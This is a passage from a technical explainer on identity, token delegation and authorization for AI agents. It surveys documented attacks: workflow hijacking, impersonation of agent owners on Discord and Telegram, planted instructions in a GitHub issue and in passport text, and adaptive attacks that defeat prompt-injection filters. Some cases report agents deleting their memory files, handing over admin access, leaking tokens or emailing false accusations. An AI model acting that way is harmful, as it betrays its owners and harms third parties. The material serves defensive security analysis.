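Scopes can also accumulate. If the assistant needs a permission that its token lacks, the payee server should reply with the missing scope. Under MCP, the program then asks for that scope and all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it may still need. An assistant that needed `payees:write` once will therefore keep requesting it, even when its next job only involves reading.

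A short expiry time limits how long a stolen access token works, but not necessarily how long the assistant keeps its access. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens without asking Alex again. To end the assistant's access, the server has to cancel the refresh token too.

MCP doesn't specify how the authorization server works internally, so these steps don't guarantee a token with an `act` field. Token Exchange, an OAuth extension, can add one. The assistant presents Alex's token and its own credential, and the authorization server returns a token that names both Alex and the assistant. Oleria, an identity-software company, explains in *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* that Alex's token can list the permitted agents in a field called `may_act`. The server then refuses the exchange for any other agent.

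### Why a server must reject another service's token

Suppose Alex's assistant also uses a travel-booking server run by another firm, and the same authorization server issues tokens for both services. The travel server receives Alex's travel token with every booking request. If the payee server accepted any genuine token, someone who had broken into the travel server could try that token there and might get in as Alex.

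The `aud` (audience) field prevents this by naming the service the token is for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every MCP server to reject a token unless the server can verify that it is the intended recipient. The program has to name the MCP server when it requests the token, but this binds the token to that server only if the authorization server supports the feature.

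MCP also forbids a server from passing on the token it receives. Suppose the payee server needs to look something up at a bank. Alex's token names the payee server as its audience, so the bank could accept it only by skipping its own audience check. That would expose the bank to tokens taken from other services too. The bank might also mistake the payee server's call for one from the assistant. The payee server must therefore get a separate token from the bank's authorization server.

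A server that connects agents to another company's service can become a confused deputy if it uses a single identity with that company for every program that connects through it. Once Alex has approved that identity, an attacker's program may be able to connect through the same server without the company asking Alex again. MCP therefore requires such a server to get Alex's consent for each newly registered program.

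These rules work only if developers implement them. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says that audience checks and naming the server in the request are both "still widely omitted".

### What a thief can do with a stolen token

MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. An attacker who finds one in the program's storage or a server's log could make requests that look legitimate. A stolen token gives access only to the services and actions it covers, and only until it expires. The program should keep bearer tokens, like any secret token, out of the model's context.

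A sender-constrained token works only for a program that holds a particular private key. With DPoP, the program uses the key to sign a proof for each request. With mutual TLS, it proves that it has the key when it sets up the encrypted connection. For a similar purpose, AgentCap's gateway checks which agent is presenting a token.

| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Sender-constrained token |
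|---|---|---|
| a copy of the token | works until it expires or someone revokes it | rejected |
| a copy of the token and the private key | works until it expires or someone revokes it | works until it expires or someone revokes it |
| influence over the model's tool calls, but no token | the program attaches the token for the attacker | the program attaches the token and supplies the proof |

FAPI, an OpenID Foundation security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers, requires sender-constrained tokens. Requiring them for `update_payee` would be sensible, but they don't stop the prompt injection in the outsider's email, because that attack doesn't require a stolen credential.

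### Narrowing a token without asking its issuer

Alex's assistant may need to give a second agent part of its access. With Token Exchange, the assistant has to request a narrower token from the authorization server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server.

Macaroons use message authentication codes, which are short values that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the right value for a new message. HMAC is a standard method for computing these codes.

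Suppose the payee server has a secret root key $K$. It generates a random identifier $n$ and computes a signature:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, n)$$

The server gives $n$ and $s_0$ to the assistant. Together they form a macaroon that permits reading and changing any payee. The assistant wants an invoice agent to work on only one supplier, so it adds the restriction $c_1$, "payee = 235". It uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

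$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$$

It passes on $n$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but keeps $s_0$. The invoice agent then needs a lookup agent to fetch the supplier's current record, so it adds $c_2$, "operation = read":

$$s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

The lookup agent receives $n$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s_2$. When it makes a request, the payee server starts from $K$, recomputes the three signatures in order and compares the last with $s_2$. If they match, the server checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

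The lookup agent might try to gain more access in three ways:

- Remove $c_2$: it would have to present $s_1$. It knows that $s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$, but it can't work backwards from the output of HMAC to the key.
- Change $c_2$ to "operation = write": it would need the HMAC of the new text under the key $s_1$, which it doesn't have.
- Add "operation = write" as a third restriction: it can compute a valid signature for this, using $s_2$ as the key. But a request must satisfy every restriction, and no single operation is both a read and a write, so the new macaroon permits nothing.

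Any holder can therefore add restrictions but can't remove them. Adding a restriction attenuates the token much as `limited_mail` attenuated access to a mailbox, but it works between computers that share only a network connection. The guarantee fails if an earlier signature leaks. For example, if the invoice agent logs $s_1$ where the lookup agent can read it, the lookup agent can drop $c_2$.

Macaroons are bearer tokens, though a restriction can tie one to a particular network address or require proof from another service. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key could also create unrestricted macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem.

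### A chain from Alex to a third agent

With either kind of token, authority should shrink at each hop. If $A_0$ is the set of Alex's rights and $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are those of the assistant, the invoice agent and the lookup agent, then

$$A_0 \supseteq A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq A_3$$

No token should outlast the one it came from, either. Suppose Alex starts the job at nine in the morning:

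| Holder | Rights | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | everything in Alex's row of the access matrix | Alex's role changes |
| Assistant | read and change any payee | noon |
| Invoice agent | read and change payee 235 | 9:10 |
| Lookup agent | read payee 235 | 9:01 |

Macaroons enforce the shrinking by design, because each new restriction can only reduce the set of permitted requests. With Token Exchange, the authorization server has to enforce it by refusing to issue a token broader than the one it receives. In return, the server can record the whole chain in nested `act` fields, with the current agent outermost:

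```
"sub": "alex",
"act": {
  "sub": "lookup-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "mail-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The payee server can then log every agent involved. A macaroon lists restrictions but doesn't necessarily name its earlier holders. Token Exchange also makes central control easier, but each delegation requires an extra request.

Suppose Alex withdraws the assistant's access at 9:05. The authorization server can immediately stop renewing or exchanging the assistant's tokens. But the invoice agent's token still works until 9:10 unless the payee server checks with the authorization server or receives a notice of the change. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services send each other such notices in near real time.

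Because agents work quickly, South suggests limiting how many calls a token allows as well as how long it lasts. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make 3,000 in those five minutes. A token valid for only two calls would limit the damage no matter how late the notice arrived, but the payee server would have to count the calls.

South calls revocation across a chain of independently narrowed tokens a critical and largely unsolved problem. Revocation is easier when all the tokens come from one macaroon and one service. If the payee server deletes the root key for $n$, every macaroon derived from it immediately stops working. Stopping only the lookup agent takes more preparation. Before handing over the macaroon, the invoice agent can add a restriction that requires fresh proof from another service that access is still allowed. If that service stops issuing proofs, the macaroon stops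 working when the last proof expires, perhaps within seconds, but the lookup agent must keep contacting the service for new proofs.

An agent's identity may also stay registered with other services after its access ends. South recommends deleting a compromised agent's identity and notifying every connected service, because any remaining registration could let the agent regain access.

Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are harder still. South judged in October 2025 that OAuth worked well when an agent used several tools within one company while its user was present. It might fall short when agents worked across companies, acted long after receiving their instructions, or served several people at once. No widely used protocol then supported agents that served several people at once, such as an assistant in a shared chat channel.

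### What is in use and what is only proposed

By late 2026, the basic parts were available, but most of the work specific to agents was still in draft or had no common standard:

| Work | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | tokens that name both user and agent | established standard |
| FAPI | sender-constrained tokens for high-risk services | established security profile |
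| MCP authorization | consent, audience checks, no forwarding of tokens | published July 2026; optional |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | a published description of the program that requests access | draft that MCP recommends |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | common fields for describing an agent's identity | proposal in 2025 |
| Agent records in SCIM, a standard for managing accounts | creating and deleting agents like staff accounts | experimental draft in 2025 |
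| Macaroons | narrowing a token without its issuer | no formal standard as of 2024, according to Madden (2024) |

Authorization is optional for MCP servers. The authorization specification doesn't apply to servers that an agent reaches through a local program's standard input and output. These servers get credentials, possibly a long-lived key, from their environment instead. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta sell identity systems for agents, but South found that these systems had limited ability to work together. CoSAI, an industry coalition, offers guidance in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

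NIST has published principles but not yet a practical guide. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. Their questions included how to handle delegation and how to apply least privilege when an agent's tasks can't be fully predicted. The project's first stage would focus on agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

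Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (October 2026) lists ten principles. The February paper had drawn more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten.

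### A valid token for a call Alex didn't intend

Like a narrow capability, a narrow token doesn't prevent parameter manipulation. Suppose the assistant gets a token for the one change to payee 235 that Alex requested, but takes the account number from the outsider's email. The token is valid and correctly identifies Alex and the assistant, so the call passes every check.

South traces this problem to the way people instruct agents. Clicking a button in ordinary software gives a definite command, but an agent has to work out what its user has authorised from free text, documents or images. Booth and colleagues likewise ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

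Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates to pass a user's authority to an agent for purchases. An Intent Mandate records the user's instructions, and a Cart Mandate records approval of a specific purchase. If Alex signs the Cart Mandate, the signature is evidence that Alex approved that purchase. If Alex authorised the task in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself when the purchase meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. An attacker can then try to steer the agent towards a bad purchase that still meets those conditions.

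The "flight plan" approach in Fisher's post also involves approving a range of actions in advance. This leads to fewer approval requests, but an unwanted action may still fall within the plan. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* describes an experimental specification from the biometrics company iProov that instead links evidence of a person's presence and approval to a single machine-readable action. For `update_payee`, that action could include the exact account number. An ordinary token with the scope `payees:write` shows only that Alex let the assistant change payees, not that Alex chose this number.

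## Where does identity verification fail in practice?

A token that names Alex and an access check that uses Priya's rights both depend on a program having correctly identified Alex or Priya earlier. In 2025 and 2026, attackers and security researchers got past this identification step many times, mostly without breaking any cryptography. Typically, the program did verify something, such as a password or a working email address, but its designers had assumed that this proved more than it did.

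### Workflows that never check the requester

Some commercial software has workflows like Alex's invoice workflow, which starts whenever anyone emails a public address. On 9 September 2026 the security company Noma published research on what it calls workflow identity hijacking. According to IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?*, an outsider sends an ordinary-sounding request to a support inbox or web form, and an AI workflow answers it using rights the outsider doesn't have. For example, someone might email a company's support address and receive information from the finance director's most recent email.

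The only credential anyone verifies is the workflow's own, which is genuine. The designer has assumed that the workflow should answer any request that reaches it. Sasi Levi of Noma distinguishes this from prompt injection, because the request is valid and the problem is whose authority the workflow uses. *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026) quotes Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio, who adds that the request contains no malicious text for a filter to find. IT Brew and Alger name no victims.

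Noma reported the weakness in a product that IT Brew calls Google Workflows, and says Google has confirmed a fix. In August, Google made two announcements about Workspace Studio, where employees build automated workflows without writing code. Neither mentions Noma, so they may not describe that fix, but both address workflows that have too many rights. In *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), Google promised that each new workflow would run with only the permissions it needs, with existing workflows to follow later. In *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, Quinney (2026) gives the example of a workflow built to send email. It can't open its owner's files in Google Drive, and anyone who hijacks it can reach only the owner's Gmail.

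That wouldn't help much in Noma's example, where the secret was in an email. Google's change limits a workflow to rights that its owner has and its task needs. The intersection rule would also limit it to the requester's rights, but Google's change doesn't. A separate setting partly closes this gap by letting administrators require the owner's approval before a workflow sends anything outside the company. The owner would then have a chance to notice that a stranger was about to receive the finance director's email.

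Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, another of the executives Alger quotes, recommends giving the workflow a short-lived token tied to the actual requester. He would also separate reading from sending, so that a workflow with access to sensitive data can't answer an unauthenticated outsider. His colleague Bradley Smith suggests starting with an audit of about a week, in which the company lists every AI workflow, finds the least trusted person who can give each one text, and assesses the workflow as if that person were hostile. BeyondTrust sells access-management software, but a company could do this audit without buying any.

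### What a sender's domain proves

Levi's simplest advice is to have the workflow's first step check who sent an email and drop it if it came from outside the organisation. He words the check as an instruction: "Please check who sent the email". If a language model does this by reading the message, it may rely on text that the outsider wrote. Ordinary code should check the sender instead, using the authentication result that the company's mail server recorded.

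That result comes from three standards, which all deal with domains, the part of an address after the @ sign:

| Standard | What the receiving server checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | whether the domain's owner has listed the sending server as allowed to send its mail | the check covers a return address that readers rarely see, and the visible sender can be different |
| DKIM | whether the message carries a valid signature from a domain and has not changed since | the signing domain can differ from the visible sender's |
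| DMARC | whether SPF or DKIM passed for the same domain as the visible sender's | who was using the account |

If the outsider forges an address at Alex's company, DMARC fails because the outsider's server is not on the company's SPF list and doesn't have its DKIM key. In its published DMARC policy, the company may ask receiving servers to reject such mail, treat it as suspicious or take no action, so the workflow can't assume that a delivered email passed. If the outsider instead registers a domain that resembles the company's, all three checks pass because the outsider controls that domain. Code that compares the whole domain will detect the difference, but a person or a model might miss it.

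A domain check done properly stops outsiders from forging a colleague's address. But Marco has an address at the company, so he would pass the check if he asked the workflow for the finance director's email. A company also can't apply the check to a support inbox, which exists to receive mail from outside.

Emails from hijacked accounts also pass identity checks. Microsoft describes attackers who took over email accounts at universities and changed payroll details in Workday, a personnel system. For the people affected, the result was much like an unauthorised call to `update_payee`. The attackers then used the accounts to send phishing emails to people at the same university and at others. Because these emails came from real accounts, an assistant that trusted its own university's domain would have trusted the internal ones.

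Attackers can also get a trusted company to send their messages. Check Point's *Phishing Campaign Leverages Trusted Google Cloud Automation Capabilities to Evade Detection* counted 9,394 phishing emails to about 3,200 customers in 14 days, all from a genuine Google address. The attackers had used a Google Cloud feature that sends automated notifications. According to Paubox, the links led through Google's own pages to a fake Microsoft login page, and Google said the attackers had misused the feature without compromising its infrastructure. Cyberwarzone's *Google Cloud phishing bypasses email filters* explains that SPF, DKIM and DMARC validate a sender through ownership of the domain, and Google owns the domain these emails came from. A workflow that acted on any authenticated notification from Google could have acted on these emails.

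### Identifiers that anyone can supply

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT support and other internal requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, also accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack. The outside program proves its identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then matches the chat user to a ServiceNow account.

In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both steps were weak for a set of ServiceNow connections meant for AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, and the linking step required only an email address. Anyone with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator. Customers' multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires something more than a password, did not prevent this because the route bypassed their login page.

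Costello writes that this by itself allowed little more than sending misleading messages to support staff. It became far more serious because ServiceNow supplied customers with an example AI agent that could create records in any table, including the tables of users and their roles. In a demonstration, Costello got the agent to create a new account and make it an administrator.

The tool that created the records was set to require confirmation each time. Costello couldn't see the agent's requests for confirmation because they went to an address he didn't control, but he could wait a few seconds and send an approval anyway. ServiceNow treated the approval as the administrator's because it came through the same conversation in which Costello was impersonating the administrator. Asking for confirmation adds no protection if the program identifies the person confirming by a method the attacker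 has already defeated.

ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the example agent a week after Costello's report. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a public record of the vulnerability, classifies it as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the agent better than it describes the faulty identity check. Costello warns that customers may have built the same weakness into their own connections, and recommends requiring MFA whenever ServiceNow links an outside identity to an account. AppOmni sells a product for securing ServiceNow, so its claim that this was the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found warrants some caution, though the technical account doesn't depend on that claim.

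*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested an even weaker identifier, the display name on the chat service Discord. Users can change their display name, but each account also has a permanent ID. One of the agents that the researchers ran on Discord, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

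The impersonator then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. Ash concluded that this was Chris, mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation. It deleted the files that held its memory and its records of the people it dealt with, and let the impersonator change its name and reassign administrative access. Discord had correctly authenticated the impersonator's account throughout, but Ash relied on the display name to decide who its owner was.

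The researchers suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so that the model could compare IDs in any channel. They call this a partial fix because other platforms may not supply a stable ID. This fix also leaves the comparison to the model. A safer design would have the surrounding program compare the IDs and offer administrative tools only to the owner's account.

These are single case studies, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Chris before one of them found the private channel. Ash also rejected some cruder claims of authority, such as fake tags granting extra privileges. But a researcher later used the same method to pose as Chris and report an invented emergency, accusing a named person of planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list.

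A program that relies on another company's identity check is exposed to that company's mistakes. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that attackers had bypassed Google's email verification to create Google Workspace accounts under other people's addresses. They could then use "Sign in with Google" to enter other companies' services. Those services confirmed that the Google login was genuine and assumed that Google had checked who owned the address. Google described the abuse as small-scale and said it fixed the problem within 72 hours of discovering it.

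### A genuine account under someone else's control

Okta, a company that sells login software, tested what happens when an attacker takes over the account a person uses to control an agent. According to IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, the team used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes orders through messaging apps. They gave it full access to a computer, including Apple's password store, and controlled it through Telegram. One of them then played an attacker who had hijacked the Telegram account.

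The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was reluctant to take risky actions, so the team persuaded it that the user understood the risks. It then displayed an access token on the computer's own screen, which a Telegram user can't see. After the team reset the agent, it no longer had a record of what was on the screen, and it sent a picture of the screen to the chat.

Telegram had verified the account, and the agent treated whoever was using it as the account's owner. The model's caution gave some protection, but it depended on the contents of the model's memory, which the attacker could erase. Ash's suspicion of the impersonator had likewise disappeared in a new channel. Okta recommends limiting what agents can access, avoiding long-lived tokens and keeping secrets in a central, secure store. If the OpenClaw agent had held no capability for the password store, the attacker could not have used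 the hijacked account to get the token.

A program can also be steered into misusing its own account. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) describes a demonstration by Pillar Security against the GitHub repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents. The attack used two of the repository's AI workflows:

1. A public agent read each new issue and posted an analysis under the account `adk-bot`. Anyone could open an issue.
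2. A more powerful agent could edit the project's code. It started only when an owner, member or collaborator posted a particular command.

Pillar planted text in an issue that led the first agent to post the command. Because `adk-bot` was a collaborator, the check passed and the second agent started. The researchers then ran their own code on the machine that handled the repository's automated jobs and obtained the bot's access token. GitHub had correctly identified the account that posted the command, but an outsider had chosen what it posted.

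Google deleted three workflows from the repository, and nothing suggests that anyone else had used the flaw. Pillar recommends a separate account for each bot, narrower permissions and, most importantly, a start signal that untrusted text can't produce. A maintainer clicking a button in a logged-in session would be one such signal.

Even a user's click doesn't prove that the user wanted the result. Zenity, another security company, showed that a link could operate ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents. The attack is a form of cross-site request forgery, in which a website receives a request from a victim's logged-in browser and accepts it as intended by the victim. Here the request created an attacker-controlled agent inside the victim's organisation. Such agents can connect to services like Outlook and Slack and run on a schedule. A more secure login would not have helped, because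 the attack used the victim's already logged-in session. The tool needs to require the user's deliberate confirmation before an agent goes live, through a step that a link cannot complete.

An attacker with a stolen token doesn't need the user's browser. Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, connects to its customers' Salesforce or Google Workspace accounts. In August 2025, attackers used months-old OAuth tokens stolen from this integration to get into more than 700 organisations (Kolhe 2026, *AI Security*). The receiving services checked that each token was valid but not that Drift was still the one presenting it.

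Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), an opinion article, finds the same pattern in breaches involving Vercel and Composio. The attackers started with a stolen token, read Gmail and Drive, then got into other systems using password-reset emails and credentials they had found. The article points out that such tokens survive a password reset, so a victim who changes a password may wrongly believe the problem is over when the company still has to find and revoke the grant.

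Russian groups have also tricked people into handing over this kind of access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026) describes phishing for OAuth grants and application-specific passwords. An application-specific password lets one program into an account without the usual second step at login. Even strong MFA doesn't protect a victim who gives away a credential that doesn't use it.

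Google is among the companies trying to replace long-lived keys. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google was offering a preview of signed agent identities that work with other companies' services and with MCP servers. Signed identities would leave fewer long-lived keys to steal. But an attacker who compromises the company running an agent may be able to request new tokens, so the services would still need a way to cut that agent off.

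### Planted text in an identity document

Banks and other companies must verify a new customer's identity, a process called KYC ("know your customer"). Some now let an AI agent read the applicant's passport. Bulatov's *KYC in the age of LLMs* describes a demonstration by the security company TrendAI in which a passport contained tiny hidden text. Text-recognition software extracted the text correctly and passed it to an agent that could query the customer database. The agent treated the text as an instruction and sent all the stored personal data to an outside address.

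In the demonstration, the document gave its holder control of the program that was supposed to examine it, but didn't get a false applicant accepted. This is an ordinary indirect prompt injection, and it would work with a genuine passport if someone could add text to the image. The designers had assumed that anything printed on an identity document was information about the applicant.

Bulatov argues that language models should never handle raw documents, and that an agent should have no tools while it handles text from one. He is the chief technology officer of OCR Studio, which sells text-recognition software for identity documents, and his argument favours his company's product. He is right that such software doesn't follow instructions in the text it reads. But in the demonstration it passed on the planted text accurately, so better text recognition wouldn't have protected the agent.

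A less drastic repair is to let only restricted fields through, as Jacob and colleagues do with typed answers. The program that checks a passport needs a name, a number and some dates, and it can refuse anything too long or in the wrong format, though the name is still a short piece of free text. The agent also doesn't need to query other customers' records or contact an outside server while it checks one applicant, so it shouldn't have tools that do either.

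### Support agents that change the wrong account

The largest documented case involved Instagram. Meta was using its AI support assistant to help people who were locked out of their accounts. Attackers asked it to send a code or reset link for someone else's account to their own email address, and it did. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images briefly appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Attackers also took short usernames, which can sell for large sums.

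The breach began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to a notice published by the Maine Attorney General (2026). The notice lists 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek reports that Meta said the true number could be lower, because the company counted accounts without two-factor login whose passwords had been reset through the tool. The real owners may have made some of those resets to recover their accounts.

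Meta's system was supposed to verify that the email address a person supplied belonged to the account, but it verified only that the person could receive email there. In a breach notice quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to compare the supplied address with the one on the account.

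Willison (2026) instead blames Meta's decision to let a chatbot take someone through the whole recovery process. He thinks the attack barely counts as prompt injection, because the attackers simply asked for access. Both criticisms seem right. If Meta's account is accurate, a working comparison in ordinary code would have blocked the request however the model responded, so the immediate fault was the missing check rather than the model's behavior. But one conversation was enough to hand over an account, and no later step caught the error. A waiting period, or a message to the old address with a way to object, would have given owners a chance to respond.

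Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the reset links. It also reset the affected accounts' passwords and put those accounts through a further security check.

Human support staff have the same weakness. Ian Goldin of Lumen's Black Lotus Labs told Krebs that people can talk human staff into giving them access to someone else's account, and that chatbots are just as eager to help. Synthetic voices and faces make it easier to impersonate someone on a call. An employee who accepts a caller because the voice sounds like Priya's is relying on evidence that an impostor can copy, just like a display name on Discord.

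The employee can avoid judging the voice by ending the call and ringing Priya on the number in the company's records. Someone at Alex's company can check a supplier's new account number the same way, by phoning the supplier on the number in the original contract, never one from the email that requested the change. The method fails if the outsider has already had the stored phone number changed, so changing a supplier's contact details should need as much checking as changing its bank details.

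### Which failures would stronger login stop?

Stronger login helps when an attacker gets in by pretending to be someone at the login step. Many of the failures happened somewhere else:

| Case | Evidence | Would stronger login have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noma's workflow hijacking | researchers' finding | no, because the requester never logs in |
| University payroll changes | attacks with victims | often, if the login resisted phishing |
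| ServiceNow impersonation | demonstration | yes, if ServiceNow had required it when linking accounts |
| "Chris" on Discord | demonstration | no, because the impersonator was properly logged in to another account |
| OpenClaw through Telegram | demonstration | it would make the account harder to hijack, but not limit the agent afterwards |
| Google's `adk-bot` | demonstration | no, because the genuine bot posted the command |
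| ChatGPT agent builder | demonstration | no, because the link used an open session |
| Drift tokens | attacks with victims | no, because the tokens worked without a new login |
| Passport text | demonstration | no, because the attack was in the document |
| Instagram recovery | attacks with victims | yes, for accounts with two-factor login |

In Microsoft's university cases, some accounts had no MFA. Other users had MFA but typed their codes into a phishing page, which relayed them to the real site. A passkey, which is a private key kept on the user's device or in a password manager, resists this attack because it works only on the website where it was registered. The fake site has a different address, so the browser won't use the passkey there, and there is no code for the user to type.

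On Instagram, even codes sent by text message seem to have been enough to stop the attack. The attackers who published a video of their method said it failed on accounts with MFA, and Meta's notice says the final login failed on those accounts. The recovery tool still sent the reset link, but the new password alone didn't open the account.

An attacker can bypass that protection if the support agent can switch off the second factor for anyone with a convincing story. People lose phones and passkeys as well as passwords, so a company needs a way to let them back in. But removing the second factor should require separate evidence, such as a recovery code that the owner saved in advance, and ordinary code should check that evidence before the support agent can make the change.

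## Do the protections hold against adaptive attackers, long sessions and mistaken policies?

Many of the attack success rates for these controls come from AgentDojo, which has a fixed set of planted instructions. A defence can score well by recognising their wording, but a real attacker who fails can reword the text and try again.

Persistence alone helps a lot. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

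$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.047$, that gives about 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Even so, the score for one attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can send a hundred emails.

### Attackers who learn from each attempt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. These work by instructing the model, training it, filtering text or running a hidden test. The attacks all followed the same loop: propose some text, score the result, keep the best attempts and use them to write new ones. On AgentDojo, one language model wrote the attempts and another scored them, with up to 800 tries per scenario. These are some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

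| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | filters text with a classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
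| PIGuard | filters text with a classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but agents using it completed only about half as many tasks. With GPT-5 Mini and no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the adaptive one succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. A zero success rate for fixed attacks therefore doesn't show that a defence has any effect.

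The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated attack tried. The automated attack succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This comparison favours the participants, because many people tried each scenario independently and the automated attack ran only once. Among the participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent.

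These attackers could see the agent's responses and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score, which is more than most outsiders would see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in use and learns only how often an attempt works. After six rounds of rewriting, attacks on GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time, up from zero for the fixed attack. For another filter, DataFilter, the rate rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent.

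### Do checks outside the model do better?

Nasr and colleagues chose not to test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, the attacks would have been certain to fail against these defences because the planted text couldn't change the plan. They also say such defences work for only a limited set of tasks.

Ma and colleagues tested four systems that restrict an agent's actions. With GPT-4o-mini, their attacks succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time with no defence and 7.7 per cent with Progent, in which a model writes a policy for each task. DRIFT partly relies on a model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent when the attackers adapted. The other two, ROPE and CaMeL, track information flow, so rewording an attack doesn't help as long as their policies are correct.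 CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

The filters did much worse when the user's request left the action open. PIGuard let through 17.3 per cent of attacks when the request named the action and all its details, but 54.2 per cent when the request was open, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request. But for many open requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, so some of that security came from blocking the work the user had asked for.

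Narisetty and colleagues aimed an attack at a specific weakness in Progent, which can add permissions after the agent has read tool results. Their planted text tried to persuade the model that makes those additions. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged three runs:

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
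| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held against the attack, but the test was weak. The researchers wrote only one attack, by hand, and they think its milder wording, which was meant for the policy model, also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. They work for LaunchSafe, a company whose security product uses the same general approach, and their paper has not been peer reviewed.

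Other tests had similar results. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), no adaptive attack got past policies fixed in advance, but when a model selected the policy, attackers got through in about 10 per cent of banking scenarios. ScopeGate, which also has a fixed policy, withstood its own adaptive test. Li and colleagues report that a small adaptive search against PACE reached none of 30 targets outside the user's authority. That is a small sample. If one target in ten were vulnerable, a random sample of 30 would include no vulnerable targets about 4 per cent of the time.

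These results suggest that controls outside the model are harder to beat than filters and prompts, and that if a control itself uses a model, that model is the most likely weak point. Persuasive wording has no effect on code that compares two account numbers, so an attacker has to find an unchecked action or a harmful one that the policy allows.

### A broken check and a wrong policy

Let $I$ be the set of actions that Alex's company wants to allow, $P$ the set its policy permits and $E$ the set the assistant can carry out. Enforcement is broken if $E \not\subseteq P$, meaning the assistant can do something the policy forbids. The policy is wrong if $P \not\subseteq I$, meaning it permits something the company doesn't want.

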